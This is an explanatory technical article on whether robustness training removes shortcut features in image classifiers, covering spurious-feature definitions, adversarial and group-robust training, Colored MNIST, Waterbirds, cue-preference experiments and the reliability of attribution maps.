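# Does robustness training remove shortcut features? Evidence from feature visualisation and attribution

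## What are shortcut features, and what does robustness training ask for?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a label. Its designers train it on a large set of labelled pictures, adjusting its parameters to minimise the average loss, which measures how wrong its answers are. This method, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM) or standard training, does not specify which property of the picture the network should use, so the network can use any property that predicts the label in the training data.

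Networks often learn a shortcut feature instead of the intended one. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects examples. One network recognises cows on grass but fails to recognise a cow at the beach. Another, built to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, did well on scans from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

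Robustness training covers any objective that trains a model to perform well under a specified change in the inputs or the data distribution. Researchers can check in several ways whether a model trained this way still depends on shortcuts such as grass or metal tokens. They can alter the cue in the picture and see how the output changes. They can also draw an attribution map, which scores each pixel or region for its contribution to one output, or make a feature visualisation, an image optimised to strongly activate a chosen part of the network. Most of this work uses image classifiers of modest size, so its results may not hold for larger systems.

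### Core, spurious and shortcut features

A core feature is a property of the input that determines the label, as the shape of a handwritten digit determines which digit it is. A spurious feature correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. Two formal definitions are common. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, require that the spurious features add no information about the label once the core features are known. They write this as $Y \perp X_S \mid X_C$, where $Y$ is the label and $X_S$ and $X_C$ are the spurious and core parts of the input. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) instead defines the core part as the one whose distribution for each label is the same in training and test, and the spurious part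 as the one whose distribution changes. The two definitions usually classify features the same way, but the colour of a digit will show that they can differ.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that a feature can match the label in every training picture and still be spurious. What counts as spurious also depends on the task. For someone sorting bird photographs by habitat, the background is the core feature and the bird is spurious.

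A shortcut feature is a spurious feature that a trained model relies on. A dataset full of spurious correlations need not produce a model with shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe shortcut features as ones that help on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fail on data from a different one. In their toy example, a small network learns to tell stars from moons. Every training star is at the top right or bottom left of the image, and every moon is at the top left or bottom right. The network classifies new images of this kind almost perfectly, but drops to random guessing once stars and moons can appear anywhere. It could also have solved the training task by using shape or by counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Rules based on location, shape or pixel count would all pass an ordinary test set, so passing it doesn't show which rule the network learned.

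Terminology varies between research communities. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that people who work on "shortcut learning", "simplicity bias" or the "Clever Hans effect" (after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from people) mostly cite their own community, although they study the same problem.

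### Reliance and encoding

"The model uses colour" can mean that the model relies on colour or that it encodes colour. A model relies on a feature if changing that feature while holding the rest of the input fixed changes its output. It encodes a feature if the feature can be read from its internal activations, whether or not the output depends on it.

A digit classifier relies on colour if its output changes when a red 7 is repainted green with its strokes unchanged. It encodes colour if a simple linear classifier, trained on the activations of its last hidden layer for a few thousand red and green digits, can use those activations to predict the colour of digits in new pictures. A model may well encode colour and still give the same answer for the red 7 and the green 7, because the output layer can assign the colour information a weight of zero.

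The gap between the two appears in trained networks. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a 20-layer network on images with two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, the easy and spurious feature, and the bottom half showed a harder core feature, such as a coat or a dress. When the top half matched the label in all training images, the network scored 0% on its worst test group, where the halves disagreed. A logistic regression on its last convolutional features, fitted to data in which the halves were unrelated, still recovered the clothing class with high accuracy, so the features contained information about clothes that the network's outputs did not show. When the bottom half showed photographs of cars and trucks instead, the regression recovered the class well only if the spurious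 correlation was below 100%.

In that experiment the network encoded a core feature without relying on it. After robustness training, the concern is that a spurious feature may no longer influence the output but remain in the activations, where a new output layer trained later could use it.

### Stable outputs under small changes

One family of objectives asks that the output stay correct when each input changes slightly. It grew out of work on adversarial examples, inputs that somebody has altered so little that a person hardly notices, and that the network nevertheless misclassifies. Adversarial training answers by training on such inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the objective as a min-max problem, the form that has since become standard. For a training set of $n$ images it reads:

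$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\; \mathrm{loss}\big(g_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\; y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th image, $y_i$ its label, and $g_\theta$ the network with parameters $\theta$. The inner problem is the attack, which finds the allowed change $\delta_i$ to each image that raises the loss most. The outer problem is the training, which chooses parameters that keep this worst loss low. In practice, the attack takes several small steps, each in the direction that increases the loss, and corrects any step that leaves the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$. Training then updates the network's parameters on the altered image instead of the original.

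The robustness requirement depends on $\mathcal{S}$, which usually contains all changes of size at most $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. Two norms are commonly used to measure size. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the attacker may change every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$ at once. The $\ell_2$ norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares of all changes, so larger changes to one region leave less room for changes to the others.

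Mądry and colleagues used the $\ell_\infty$ norm, with a budget of 0.3 for MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the budget was 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 on the 0 to 1 scale can turn any image uniformly grey, which makes it impossible to classify. Within the budget, adversarial training worked well on MNIST. A standard network's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under a simple one-step attack, while the adversarially trained network was still 89.3% accurate under the strongest attack they tried. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network's accuracy under the strongest attack was 45.8%.

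### Good performance when the correlation changes

The other family of methods addresses the correlation between cue and label without altering individual images. This correlation may be strong in the training data and weak or reversed elsewhere. The methods need extra information about where it differs.

- Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), as Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, apply it, splits the training data into groups by label and spurious feature and minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest.
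- IRM, from Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, takes training data from several environments and looks for an internal representation on which one and the same classifier is optimal in all of them.
- Last-layer retraining, the method of Kirichenko and colleagues, keeps a network from standard training as it is and refits only its final linear layer, on a small set of data in which the cue no longer predicts the label.

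Adversarial training requires its user to choose a norm and a perturbation budget, but not to identify the suspicious cue or supply examples without it. This is a large practical advantage, but it also raises the question of what information about the cue the method could have.

### Colored MNIST and Waterbirds

Arjovsky and colleagues built the Colored MNIST dataset to show when a model uses colour. They made it from the MNIST digits in three steps.

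1. Digits 0 to 4 get the preliminary label 0, digits 5 to 9 the label 1.
2. The final label is the preliminary one, flipped with probability 25%.
3. The colour follows the final label, red for 1 and green for 0, except that it too flips with some probability: 20% in one training environment, 10% in the other, and 90% in the test environment.

Colour therefore agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test. A model that uses only colour has these same accuracies. A model that identifies the shape perfectly and ignores colour is right whenever step 2 did not flip the label, which is 75% of the time in both training and test.

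| Rule | Training, environment 1 | Training, environment 2 | Training average | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |
| Shape only | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

When shape and colour disagree in the pooled training data, colour predicts the label correctly more often, so the most accurate rule always follows colour. Adding shape therefore cannot raise accuracy above 85%. A network that exceeds 85% in training must have memorised some of the random flips.

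Because the colour follows the label after noise has flipped it, colour carries information about the flip that the shape does not. Even someone who knows the digit can guess the label better after seeing its colour, so colour would not count as spurious here under the conditional-independence definition of Moayeri and colleagues. The definition that matters for Colored MNIST is the one based on changing distributions, and colour is spurious under it because its relation to the label reverses in the test set.

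Waterbirds is closer to ordinary photographs. Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of existing pictures and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

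Label and background together define four groups, and worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Sagawa and colleagues weight the groups in their test average by their share of the training data, so a model that looked only at the background would average 95% but score 0% on both mismatched groups. Their network from standard training averaged 97.3% and reached 60.0% on its worst group, so it evidently used the bird to some extent but relied far too much on the background. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes a known error in the dataset, where three landbird species are labelled as waterbirds, so all such figures call for a little caution.

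On Waterbirds, the bird determines the label, so a model could in principle ignore the background without losing any accuracy. On Colored MNIST, however, ignoring colour lowers training accuracy by ten percentage points, so any objective that rewards only average training accuracy favours using colour.

### Robust does not mean core

The two families of objective draw different lines through the set of features. For adversarial training the relevant line runs between robust and non-robust features, which Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define for labels $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$. A feature $f$ is any function that turns an image into a number. It is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation stays positive after an attacker has done the worst that the budget allows:

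$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\, f(x)\right] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

with $\Delta(x)$ the set of allowed changes. A non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second. Ilyas and colleagues argue that the adversarial loss keeps a classifier from learning such features, since the attacker can turn them against it. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports a tidy small-scale case: in toy models whose non-robust features the experimenters had fixed in advance, adversarial training dropped exactly those.

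Neither condition depends on whether the feature determines the label or whether the correlation will hold in other data. A feature can therefore be robust or non-robust whether or not it is a shortcut, though *Natural Jammers* (2026) says the prevailing view is that non-robust features are "spurious shortcuts". Some surely are. The entries in the lower row of the table are hypothetical.

| | Core | Spurious |
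|---|---|---|
| **Robust** | Shape of a digit; outline of a bird | Strong red or green of a digit; water or forest behind a bird |
| **Non-robust** | Faint feather markings that separate two similar species | Faint sensor noise from the camera that took most pictures of one class |

The colour in Colored MNIST belongs in the upper right cell. If colour and shape are coded as $+1$ or $-1$, the usefulness of colour in the pooled training data is $0.85 - 0.15 = 0.70$, and that of shape is $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.50$. If a full red stroke has the value 1 in the red channel and 0 in the green one, an $\ell_\infty$ attacker with a budget of 0.3 can lower the red only to 0.7 and raise the green only to 0.3, so the brightest value in the picture is still red. A rule that checks which channel holds the brightest value therefore gives the same answer whatever the attacker does, and colour keeps its full usefulness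 of 0.70 under attack, while shape cannot exceed 0.50 even without an attack.

An objective that removes fragile features therefore does not directly discourage reliance on a strong colour difference. At this budget, the colour rule even has a lower error under attack (15%) than the shape rule (at least 25%). Nor does the objective directly discourage reliance on any other cue that is large compared with the budget because, as Moayeri and colleagues note, it takes a larger perturbation to change a feature that has been scaled up.

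This does not prove that adversarially trained networks keep their shortcuts, because training may change what a network learns in ways the objective does not specify. The evidence is also mixed. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) identifies counterexamples, at small perturbation budgets, to an earlier finding that adversarial training can make models worse when the data distribution shifts. Group and invariance objectives target the correlation, but a model can satisfy them by giving colour no weight in the output while still encoding it internally. A better score or a cleaner-looking attribution map after robustness training could therefore mean that the model has stopped relying on the cue, that it has stopped encoding it, or that only the map has improved.

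## Why do networks use colour when shape would do?

In Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the noisy training labels more often than shape does, so a network has a statistical reason to use it. But networks also tend to use colour when shape would predict the label equally well. This tendency to decide by one cue when several are equally good is called feature dominance. Geirhos and colleagues compare it to the "Principle of Least Effort" in linguistics, which covers habits such as shortening "airplane" to "plane". The effort of saying a word depends on its length, the speech organs and the speaker's earlier experience of the language. Similarly, what counts as effort for a network depends on its architecture and training data.

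### A contest between equally good cues

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, built training sets in which every cue predicts the label perfectly, so a network can reach 100% training accuracy using any one of them. They mainly used DSprites, a dataset of triangles, squares and ellipses on a black background, to which they added colour. The four cues were colour, scale, shape and orientation, and all four changed together across the three classes. One class might contain only large red squares within a certain range of angles, and another only small green ellipses within a different range.

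The test images combine the cues freely. Four cues with three values each give 81 combinations, and the network saw only three of them in training. Scimeca and colleagues score the network's answers once for each cue, taking the correct label from that cue alone. Suppose that in training small objects belonged to class 1, triangles to class 2 and blue objects to class 3. The network's answer for a small blue triangle then shows which cue it followed. A network that uses only colour scores 100% when colour sets the label and 33.3%, which is chance level, when any other cue does.

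They trained three kinds of network: a fully connected one with five hidden layers, a 20-layer convolutional network (ResNet20), and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They trained each one ten times from different random starting points. All three had nearly 100% accuracy when scored by colour. The fully connected network and the transformer scored at chance on every other cue, while ResNet20 also learned to use scale, shape and orientation to some extent, in that order.

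On UTKFace, a set of face photographs labelled by age, gender and ethnicity, the networks favoured ethnicity, then gender, then age, though less strongly. When Scimeca and colleagues varied the dominant cue at random in training, so that it no longer predicted the label, the networks switched to the next one, from colour to scale on DSprites and from ethnicity to gender on UTKFace.

The researchers' explanation starts from the loss surface, which is the training loss as a function of all the network's parameters. Many parameter settings fit the ambiguous training set perfectly, some by using colour and others by using shape or orientation. To find settings of each kind, the researchers trained ResNet20 on data in which only the chosen cue predicted the label. The loss surface was flatter and wider around the colour solutions than around the orientation solutions.

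They then disturbed the parameters of each solution and retrained the network on the ambiguous data. Networks that had used colour returned to it even after large disturbances, while networks that had used another cue drifted towards colour as the disturbance grew. The colour solutions therefore seem to occupy a much larger region of parameter space, which makes training more likely to end there.

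Scimeca and colleagues attribute the size of the region to the simplicity of the cue. The exact measure of simplicity is the length of the shortest program that computes a function. This length cannot be computed, so they instead looked for the smallest version of ResNet20 that could fit the labels for each cue with under 1% training error.

| Cue | Preference of ResNet20 | Size of region | Parameters needed |
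|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1st | 1st | 1,200 |
| Scale | 2nd | 3rd | 4,600 |
| Shape | 3rd | 2nd | 17,600 |
| Orientation | 4th | 4th | more than 273,000 |

The order of preference matches the order of complexity, although scale and shape swap places when ranked by the size of their regions. Earlier work argued that a network with randomly drawn parameters computes a function $f$ with probability at most about $2^{-aK(f)+b}$, where $K(f)$ is the complexity of $f$ and $a$ and $b$ are constants. Simple functions can therefore be exponentially more common than complex ones. The link between this theory and the observed preferences is loose, because training does not draw parameters at random and four cues from one synthetic dataset are a small sample.

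### Predictivity and availability

In the DSprites contest, the cues are equally useful. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, asked what happens when the easier cue is less useful. They distinguished a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which covers whatever makes a model use the feature more than its predictivity would justify. A more available feature is easier for the model to extract.

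Their synthetic data vary the two independently. Each example has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$ and two hidden numbers, $z_c$ for the core feature and $z_s$ for the potential shortcut. Each number comes from a bell curve centred at $+\mu_i$ for one label and $-\mu_i$ for the other. The network never sees these numbers directly. It receives a vector $x$ with 100 entries that mixes them:

$$\rho_i = \Pr\big(y = \mathrm{sign}(z_i)\big), \qquad x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c$$

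The predictivity $\rho_i$ is the share of examples in which the feature's sign matches the label. It depends only on $\mu_i$. The vectors $w_s$ and $w_c$ are fixed random unit vectors. The amplification $\alpha_i$ sets how strongly a feature appears in the input. Doubling $\alpha_i$ makes the feature more available but leaves its predictivity unchanged, because the sign of $z_i$ stays the same. Hermann and colleagues can also make a feature less available by nesting it, passing it through layers of a random nonlinear network that the classifier then has to undo.

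A good classifier should use the less predictive feature a little, since it still carries some information. Hermann and colleagues therefore compare each network with the statistically optimal classifier and call the excess reliance on the potential shortcut, $z_s$, the shortcut bias. In one of their settings, the core feature has a predictivity of 0.9 and the potential shortcut 0.85, and the two have a correlation of 0.6 within each class. The optimal classifier then gives the core feature about two and a half times as much weight as the potential shortcut.

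When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification, they relied more on a shortcut even when it was less predictive than the core feature. A shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 and 64 times the amplification of the core feature produced a clear bias. The bias was stronger in deeper networks, and stronger in networks with nonlinear units than in purely linear ones.

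In a theoretical analysis of very wide networks with one hidden layer, linear networks have no availability bias. Networks with ReLU units, which pass on positive values and set negative ones to zero, are more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product $\alpha_i\mu_i$, where $\alpha_i$ is the feature's amplification and $\mu_i$ increases with its predictivity. For a shortcut with predictivity 0.85 and a core feature with predictivity 0.9, the values of $\mu_i$ are about 1.04 and 1.28, so the network should be more sensitive to the shortcut once the shortcut's amplification is more than about 1.24 times that of the core feature. The derivation relies on several approximations and predicts only the direction of the bias, not its size, so 1.24 is not a reliable threshold for real networks.

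The effect also appeared in images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square, used the colour of each shape to encode one of the two features, and varied the shapes' areas to control how available each feature was. ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, was biased towards the larger shape even when its colour was less predictive. On Waterbirds, the same architecture relied on the background more than an optimal classifier would. Enlarging the bird or removing patches or colour from the background improved accuracy on birds shown against the wrong background.

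Availability is harder to define or measure outside such experiments. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) notes that researchers agree that neural networks learn simple features more easily, but not on what "simple" means. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) proposes a measure for realistic data, based on the neural tangent kernel, which records how much a training step on one image changes the output for another. By this measure, a feature is available if it aligns with the patterns the network learns fastest. Without an independent measure of availability, saying that a network used colour because colour was more available only restates the result.

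### Is colour special or merely strong?

In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) suggest that the number of pixels in a feature, which is easy to count, may explain why networks prefer it. They drew ten features on a black background: four coloured circles, three shapes and three textures. Each class combined two of them, such as a plus sign and a blue circle, so that either was enough to identify the class. They trained ResNet18 on these classes, then tested it on new images that combined features from different classes.

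The network preferred features with more pixels, whatever their type. When Wolff and Wolff swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest features, the preferences reversed. When they equalised signal strength, they found no preference for colour, shape or texture. With pixel count held constant, the network used the blue circle less when its hue varied randomly or when the circle was missing from some training images of its class. Shifting its hue towards that of the green circle weakened the preference for both circles.

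The choice of test images can also create an apparent preference for texture. Wolff and Wolff tested a 50-layer network, trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, on a well-known set of pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. When the network classified a picture by either shape or texture, it used shape 21.4% of the time. But the texture also filled the area around the object. After they masked that area, the same network used shape 66.3% of the time, and after they also shrank the object to half its size, it used shape 87.7% of the time.

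Pixel count cannot be the whole explanation, though. Wolnitza and Dellen (2019), in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, gave fully connected networks black-and-white images with two cues of exactly 27 pixels each. One cue was a scatter of dots, spread evenly, concentrated in the centre or concentrated in the corners, depending on the class. The other was three symbols, each "+" or "x", placed at random positions, with the mix of symbols indicating the class. A network trained on both cues reached 96.17% accuracy on images with only the dots and 33.26%, the level of guessing, on images with only the symbols. The network could learn the symbols perfectly when they were the only cue, but this took an average of 849 passes through the data, compared with 95 for the dots.

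The preference disappeared when the dots became less reliable. With misleading dots in 23% of the training images, the same network scored 85.01% on symbols alone and 77.38% on dots alone, so it had learned both cues.

In DSprites, colour, shape and orientation belong to the same object and occupy the same pixels, so pixel count does not explain that result either. But repainting a square changes every pixel in it, while rotating it slightly changes only pixels near the edge. A network can also read colour from any single pixel of the object, whereas shape depends on the arrangement of many pixels. This suggests that networks use colour over shape because colour usually makes a large and easily read difference to the input. When experimenters remove that advantage, as Wolff and Wolff did, little evidence remains that networks favour colour itself.

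### How much of the image does colour explain?

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, measure the size of that difference as a share of variance. They use a version of Colored MNIST without the random label flips, so the digit determines the label completely, while colour matches it in 90% of images. For each grouping of the images, by colour or by digit class (0 to 4 or 5 to 9), they calculate how far the average image of each group lies from the overall average $\mu$:

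$$\text{share of variance} = \frac{\sum_g N_g\,\lVert \mu_g-\mu\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i-\mu\rVert^2}$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $N_g$ is the number of images in group $g$, and $\mu_g$ is their average. Colour explains 25.43% of the pixel variance, and the digit class explains 16.61%.

The gap between colour and shape is much wider than it appears from these figures. Because colour matches the class in 90% of images, the average colours of the two digit classes differ by $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ of the full difference between red and green. With classes of equal size, that alone gives the digit class a share of $0.8^2 \times 25.43\%$, or about 16.3%, which leaves well under one percentage point for shape. Shape's share is so small partly because of the task's design. The average of a 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 looks much like the average of a 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, so the strokes hardly separate the two classes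 until a network has learned to recognise individual digits.

The same reasoning would explain Wolnitza and Dellen's results with dots and symbols. Dots concentrated in the centre produce a different average image from dots concentrated in the corners, but symbols at random positions produce nearly the same average image for every class, even though they use as many pixels as the dots.

Li and colleagues argue that networks first learn the features with the most variance, which favours colour early in training. In their experiments, the networks learned colour quickly, and the digit became dominant only later. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) argues that a network relies less on a visible cue if the cue is unreliable early in training.

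To explain what happens after the early phase, Li and colleagues model training as an evolutionary game. Each training image is a player that can push the parameters towards either a part of the network that handles the digit or a part that handles colour. The payoff of each strategy is the drop in the image's own loss after an update, and more images adopt the strategy with the higher payoff in the next round. In this model, training on the whole dataset ends with every image on the colour strategy. Training on small random batches can end with every image on the digit strategy, because the mix of strategies varies from batch to batch and a minority strategy can do well in some of them.

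The evidence for this part is weaker. The model assumes that the network contains separate parts for the two features, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it matches real mini-batch training only approximately. In their experiment, a network trained on the whole dataset at once reached a test accuracy of 97.10%, and one trained in batches of 128 reached 98.06%. They interpret the higher accuracy as a sign of weaker shortcut bias. But colour also matched the class in the test data, so a rule based on colour alone would have scored about 90%. Both networks evidently relied heavily on the digit, and a one-point gap on such data is weak evidence about their use of colour.

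In another test, they froze a trained network and refitted only its output layer, once to predict the digit class and once the colour, with a penalty that pushed unneeded weights towards zero. Of the 32 neurons in the last hidden layer, three carried the digit class and one the colour. The network encoded both features, in different neurons, regardless of which one it mainly relied on for its output.

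### Feature strength in a language model

Text classifiers show feature dominance too. The language model Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned to tell code from prose using only Spanish code and English prose, learns to sort by language. It labels Spanish prose as code and English code as prose.

Across 37 text features, ranging from capital letters to lying, a single strength score for each feature predicts which of two a classifier will rely on when either would work. For fine-tuned models, the scores predicted this correctly for 92.4% of the pairs not used to fit them. Lying and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) were among the weakest features, so a classifier meant to detect lies could easily learn a stronger feature that happened to accompany them. The scores also depend on the method, since linear classifiers fitted to the model's activations gave a ranking that agreed only weakly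 with the one from fine-tuning. These results are preliminary because AI tools carried out most of the experiments and nobody reviewed the code in detail.

### When one cue goes, another may take over

Networks have an order of preference among cues, which makes it harder to test whether robustness training has worked. A DSprites network that no longer responds to colour may have switched to another shortcut. When colour was useless in training, the networks of Scimeca and colleagues turned to scale. A network that judges by scale would pass a test that repaints the objects and checks the answers, even though it still ignores shape.

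Those networks learned from scratch on data without the colour cue, but repairing an already trained model can have a similar effect. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) describes earlier findings of a "Whac-a-Mole" effect, in which reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut increases its reliance on another. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey, reports the same pattern in language models. In theory, a model that gives the same answer under every possible change to the spurious features must be using only the core feature. But as *Peel, Don't Whack* points out, real data contain several shortcuts, and any set of edits covers only some of them.

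*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* similarly criticises the usual evaluations for confirming that a model avoids a known shortcut without checking that it uses meaningful features instead. A more informative test changes several cues independently, including the core feature, and reports accuracy against each one, as the DSprites contest does, though it still covers only labelled cues. On UTKFace, the networks classified images perfectly when all the cues agreed, yet age, gender and ethnicity together could not account for that accuracy. Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks were also using an unlabelled cue.

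## How do attribution maps show reliance, and how often are they right?

An attribution map could in principle reveal a cue that nobody suspected, whereas a test that recombines cues covers only labelled ones. For example, high scores on the water behind a bird would suggest that a network relies on the background to classify the image as "waterbird".

An attribution map that highlights a feature would only suggest that the network relies on it, because most attribution methods use the network's internal calculations to estimate how changing the feature would affect the output, without actually changing it. Different methods can give quite different estimates for the same network and image.

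### Five ways to score a pixel

Write $F(x)$ for the network's score for one class on the image $x$, and $x_i$ for the value of pixel $i$. The simplest method, the input gradient, scores each pixel by how fast $F$ changes with it:

$$g_i = \left|\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

One backward pass through the network gives the scores for all pixels at once, but the maps are usually noisy. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) explains that in networks with ReLU units, the gradient can differ sharply between two images that look identical to a person. A variant called SmoothGrad therefore averages the gradients over several copies of the image, each with random noise added. Guided backpropagation, another variant, produces sharper maps by discarding negative values during the backward pass.

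The gradient describes only very small changes, so it can fail to detect a cue altogether. Suppose an image contains two cues with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, and either is enough for the full class score, so that $F = \min(x_1 + x_2,\, 1)$. When both are fully present, with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, weakening one slightly leaves $F$ at 1, so both gradients are zero even though the score comes entirely from the two cues.

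Integrated gradients deals with this problem by comparing the image with a baseline $x'$, often a black picture. It adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the image:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt, \qquad \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

The method's main advantage is given by the second equation. The scores of all pixels sum to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline, so each score is a share of a known total. In the example with two cues, take the baseline to be an image without either. Both gradients are 1 along the first half of the line, where $x_1 + x_2$ is below 1, and 0 along the second half. Each cue therefore scores 0.5, and the sum is 1, as the equation requires. However, the scores depend on the choice of baseline. A pixel that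 has the same value in the image and the baseline always scores zero, so with a black baseline, a black mark scores zero however much the network relies on it.

Grad-CAM works with regions instead of pixels. It uses the last convolutional layer, which consists of many small grids of activations called channels. Let $A^k_{uv}$ be the activation of channel $k$ at grid position $(u,v)$, and $Z$ the number of positions. The method first averages the gradient of $F$ over each channel, then uses these averages as weights for adding up the channels:

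$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial F}{\partial A^k_{uv}}, \qquad M_{uv} = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k w_k A^k_{uv}\Big)$$

Finally, Grad-CAM enlarges the map $M$ to the size of the image. The result looks smooth, but for a common network such as ResNet-50, $M$ has only 7 by 7 positions before enlargement for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Each position corresponds to a 32 by 32 pixel square, so Grad-CAM cannot separate a small tag from what is next to it.

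Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the class score back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron divides the amount it receives among the neurons that feed it, roughly in proportion to how much each contributed to its activation. The total stays about the same from layer to layer, down to the pixels.

Occlusion covers one part of the image, for example with a grey square, and records how far the class score drops. It then moves the square and repeats the measurement. Of the five methods, this comes closest to measuring reliance, because it changes the input. But the square removes everything beneath it, whether core or spurious, and the network may react to the square itself, which was absent from its training images. Occlusion also fails in the example with two cues, because covering either one leaves the score at 1, so both cues get an attribution of zero.

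### Comparing a map with an object mask

Researchers often score a map by comparing it with a mask, a hand-drawn outline of the object. They keep the part of the map with the highest values and calculate the intersection-over-union (IoU), which is the area that this part and the mask share divided by the total area they cover.

For example, a picture might be divided into 100 cells, 20 of which contain the bird. If 12 of the map's 20 highest-scoring cells lie on the bird, the shared area is 12 cells and the combined area is $20 + 20 - 12 = 28$, so the IoU is $12/28 \approx 0.43$. If the ten highest-scoring cells all lie on the bird and one keeps only those, the IoU rises to $10/20 = 0.50$. The IoU therefore depends on how much of the map one keeps as well as on the map.

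A more serious problem is that the mask outlines what the network should use. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, give the example of a network that recognises baseball bats by the presence of a hitter and a glove. An accurate map of this network would score poorly against a mask of the bat, while a map that wrongly highlighted the bat would score well. Masks exist for some photograph collections, such as RIVAL10, but a low IoU there could mean either that the network uses a shortcut or that the map is wrong, and we can't tell which without already knowing what the network relies on.

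### Randomising the network

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed two checks that need neither a mask nor a known shortcut. One replaces the network's learned parameters with random ones. The other trains a network on randomly shuffled labels. A map that reflects what the network has learned about the task should look different in both cases. According to Kim and colleagues, only a few methods passed, including the input gradient and Grad-CAM.

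An attribution method that produces much the same map for a trained network and a random one cannot show what the network learned in training. Passing randomisation tests is much weaker evidence than failing them, because it shows only that the map depends on the parameters and the labels. A map can change completely when the parameters change and still highlight the wrong part of the image both times.

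### Planted tags, stripes and blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted a signal in the training images of one class, so they knew what a correct explanation should contain. They used hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays, and dog photographs sorted by breed. The signal was a hospital tag with the letters "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blur over the background.

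Before looking at any explanation, they measured reliance directly. They took images that the network did not assign to the signal's class, added the signal and counted how often the network switched to that class. They called a network "spurious" if it switched more than 85% of the time, and "normal" if it switched less than 10% of the time for every class and all three signals.

They then compared attribution maps with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. Their similarity measure approaches 1 for identical pictures. They read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives their results for the tag. The first number in each cell is for a network that relies on the tag, and the second is for a normal network given the same tagged images.

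| Attribution method | Bone age | Knee | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
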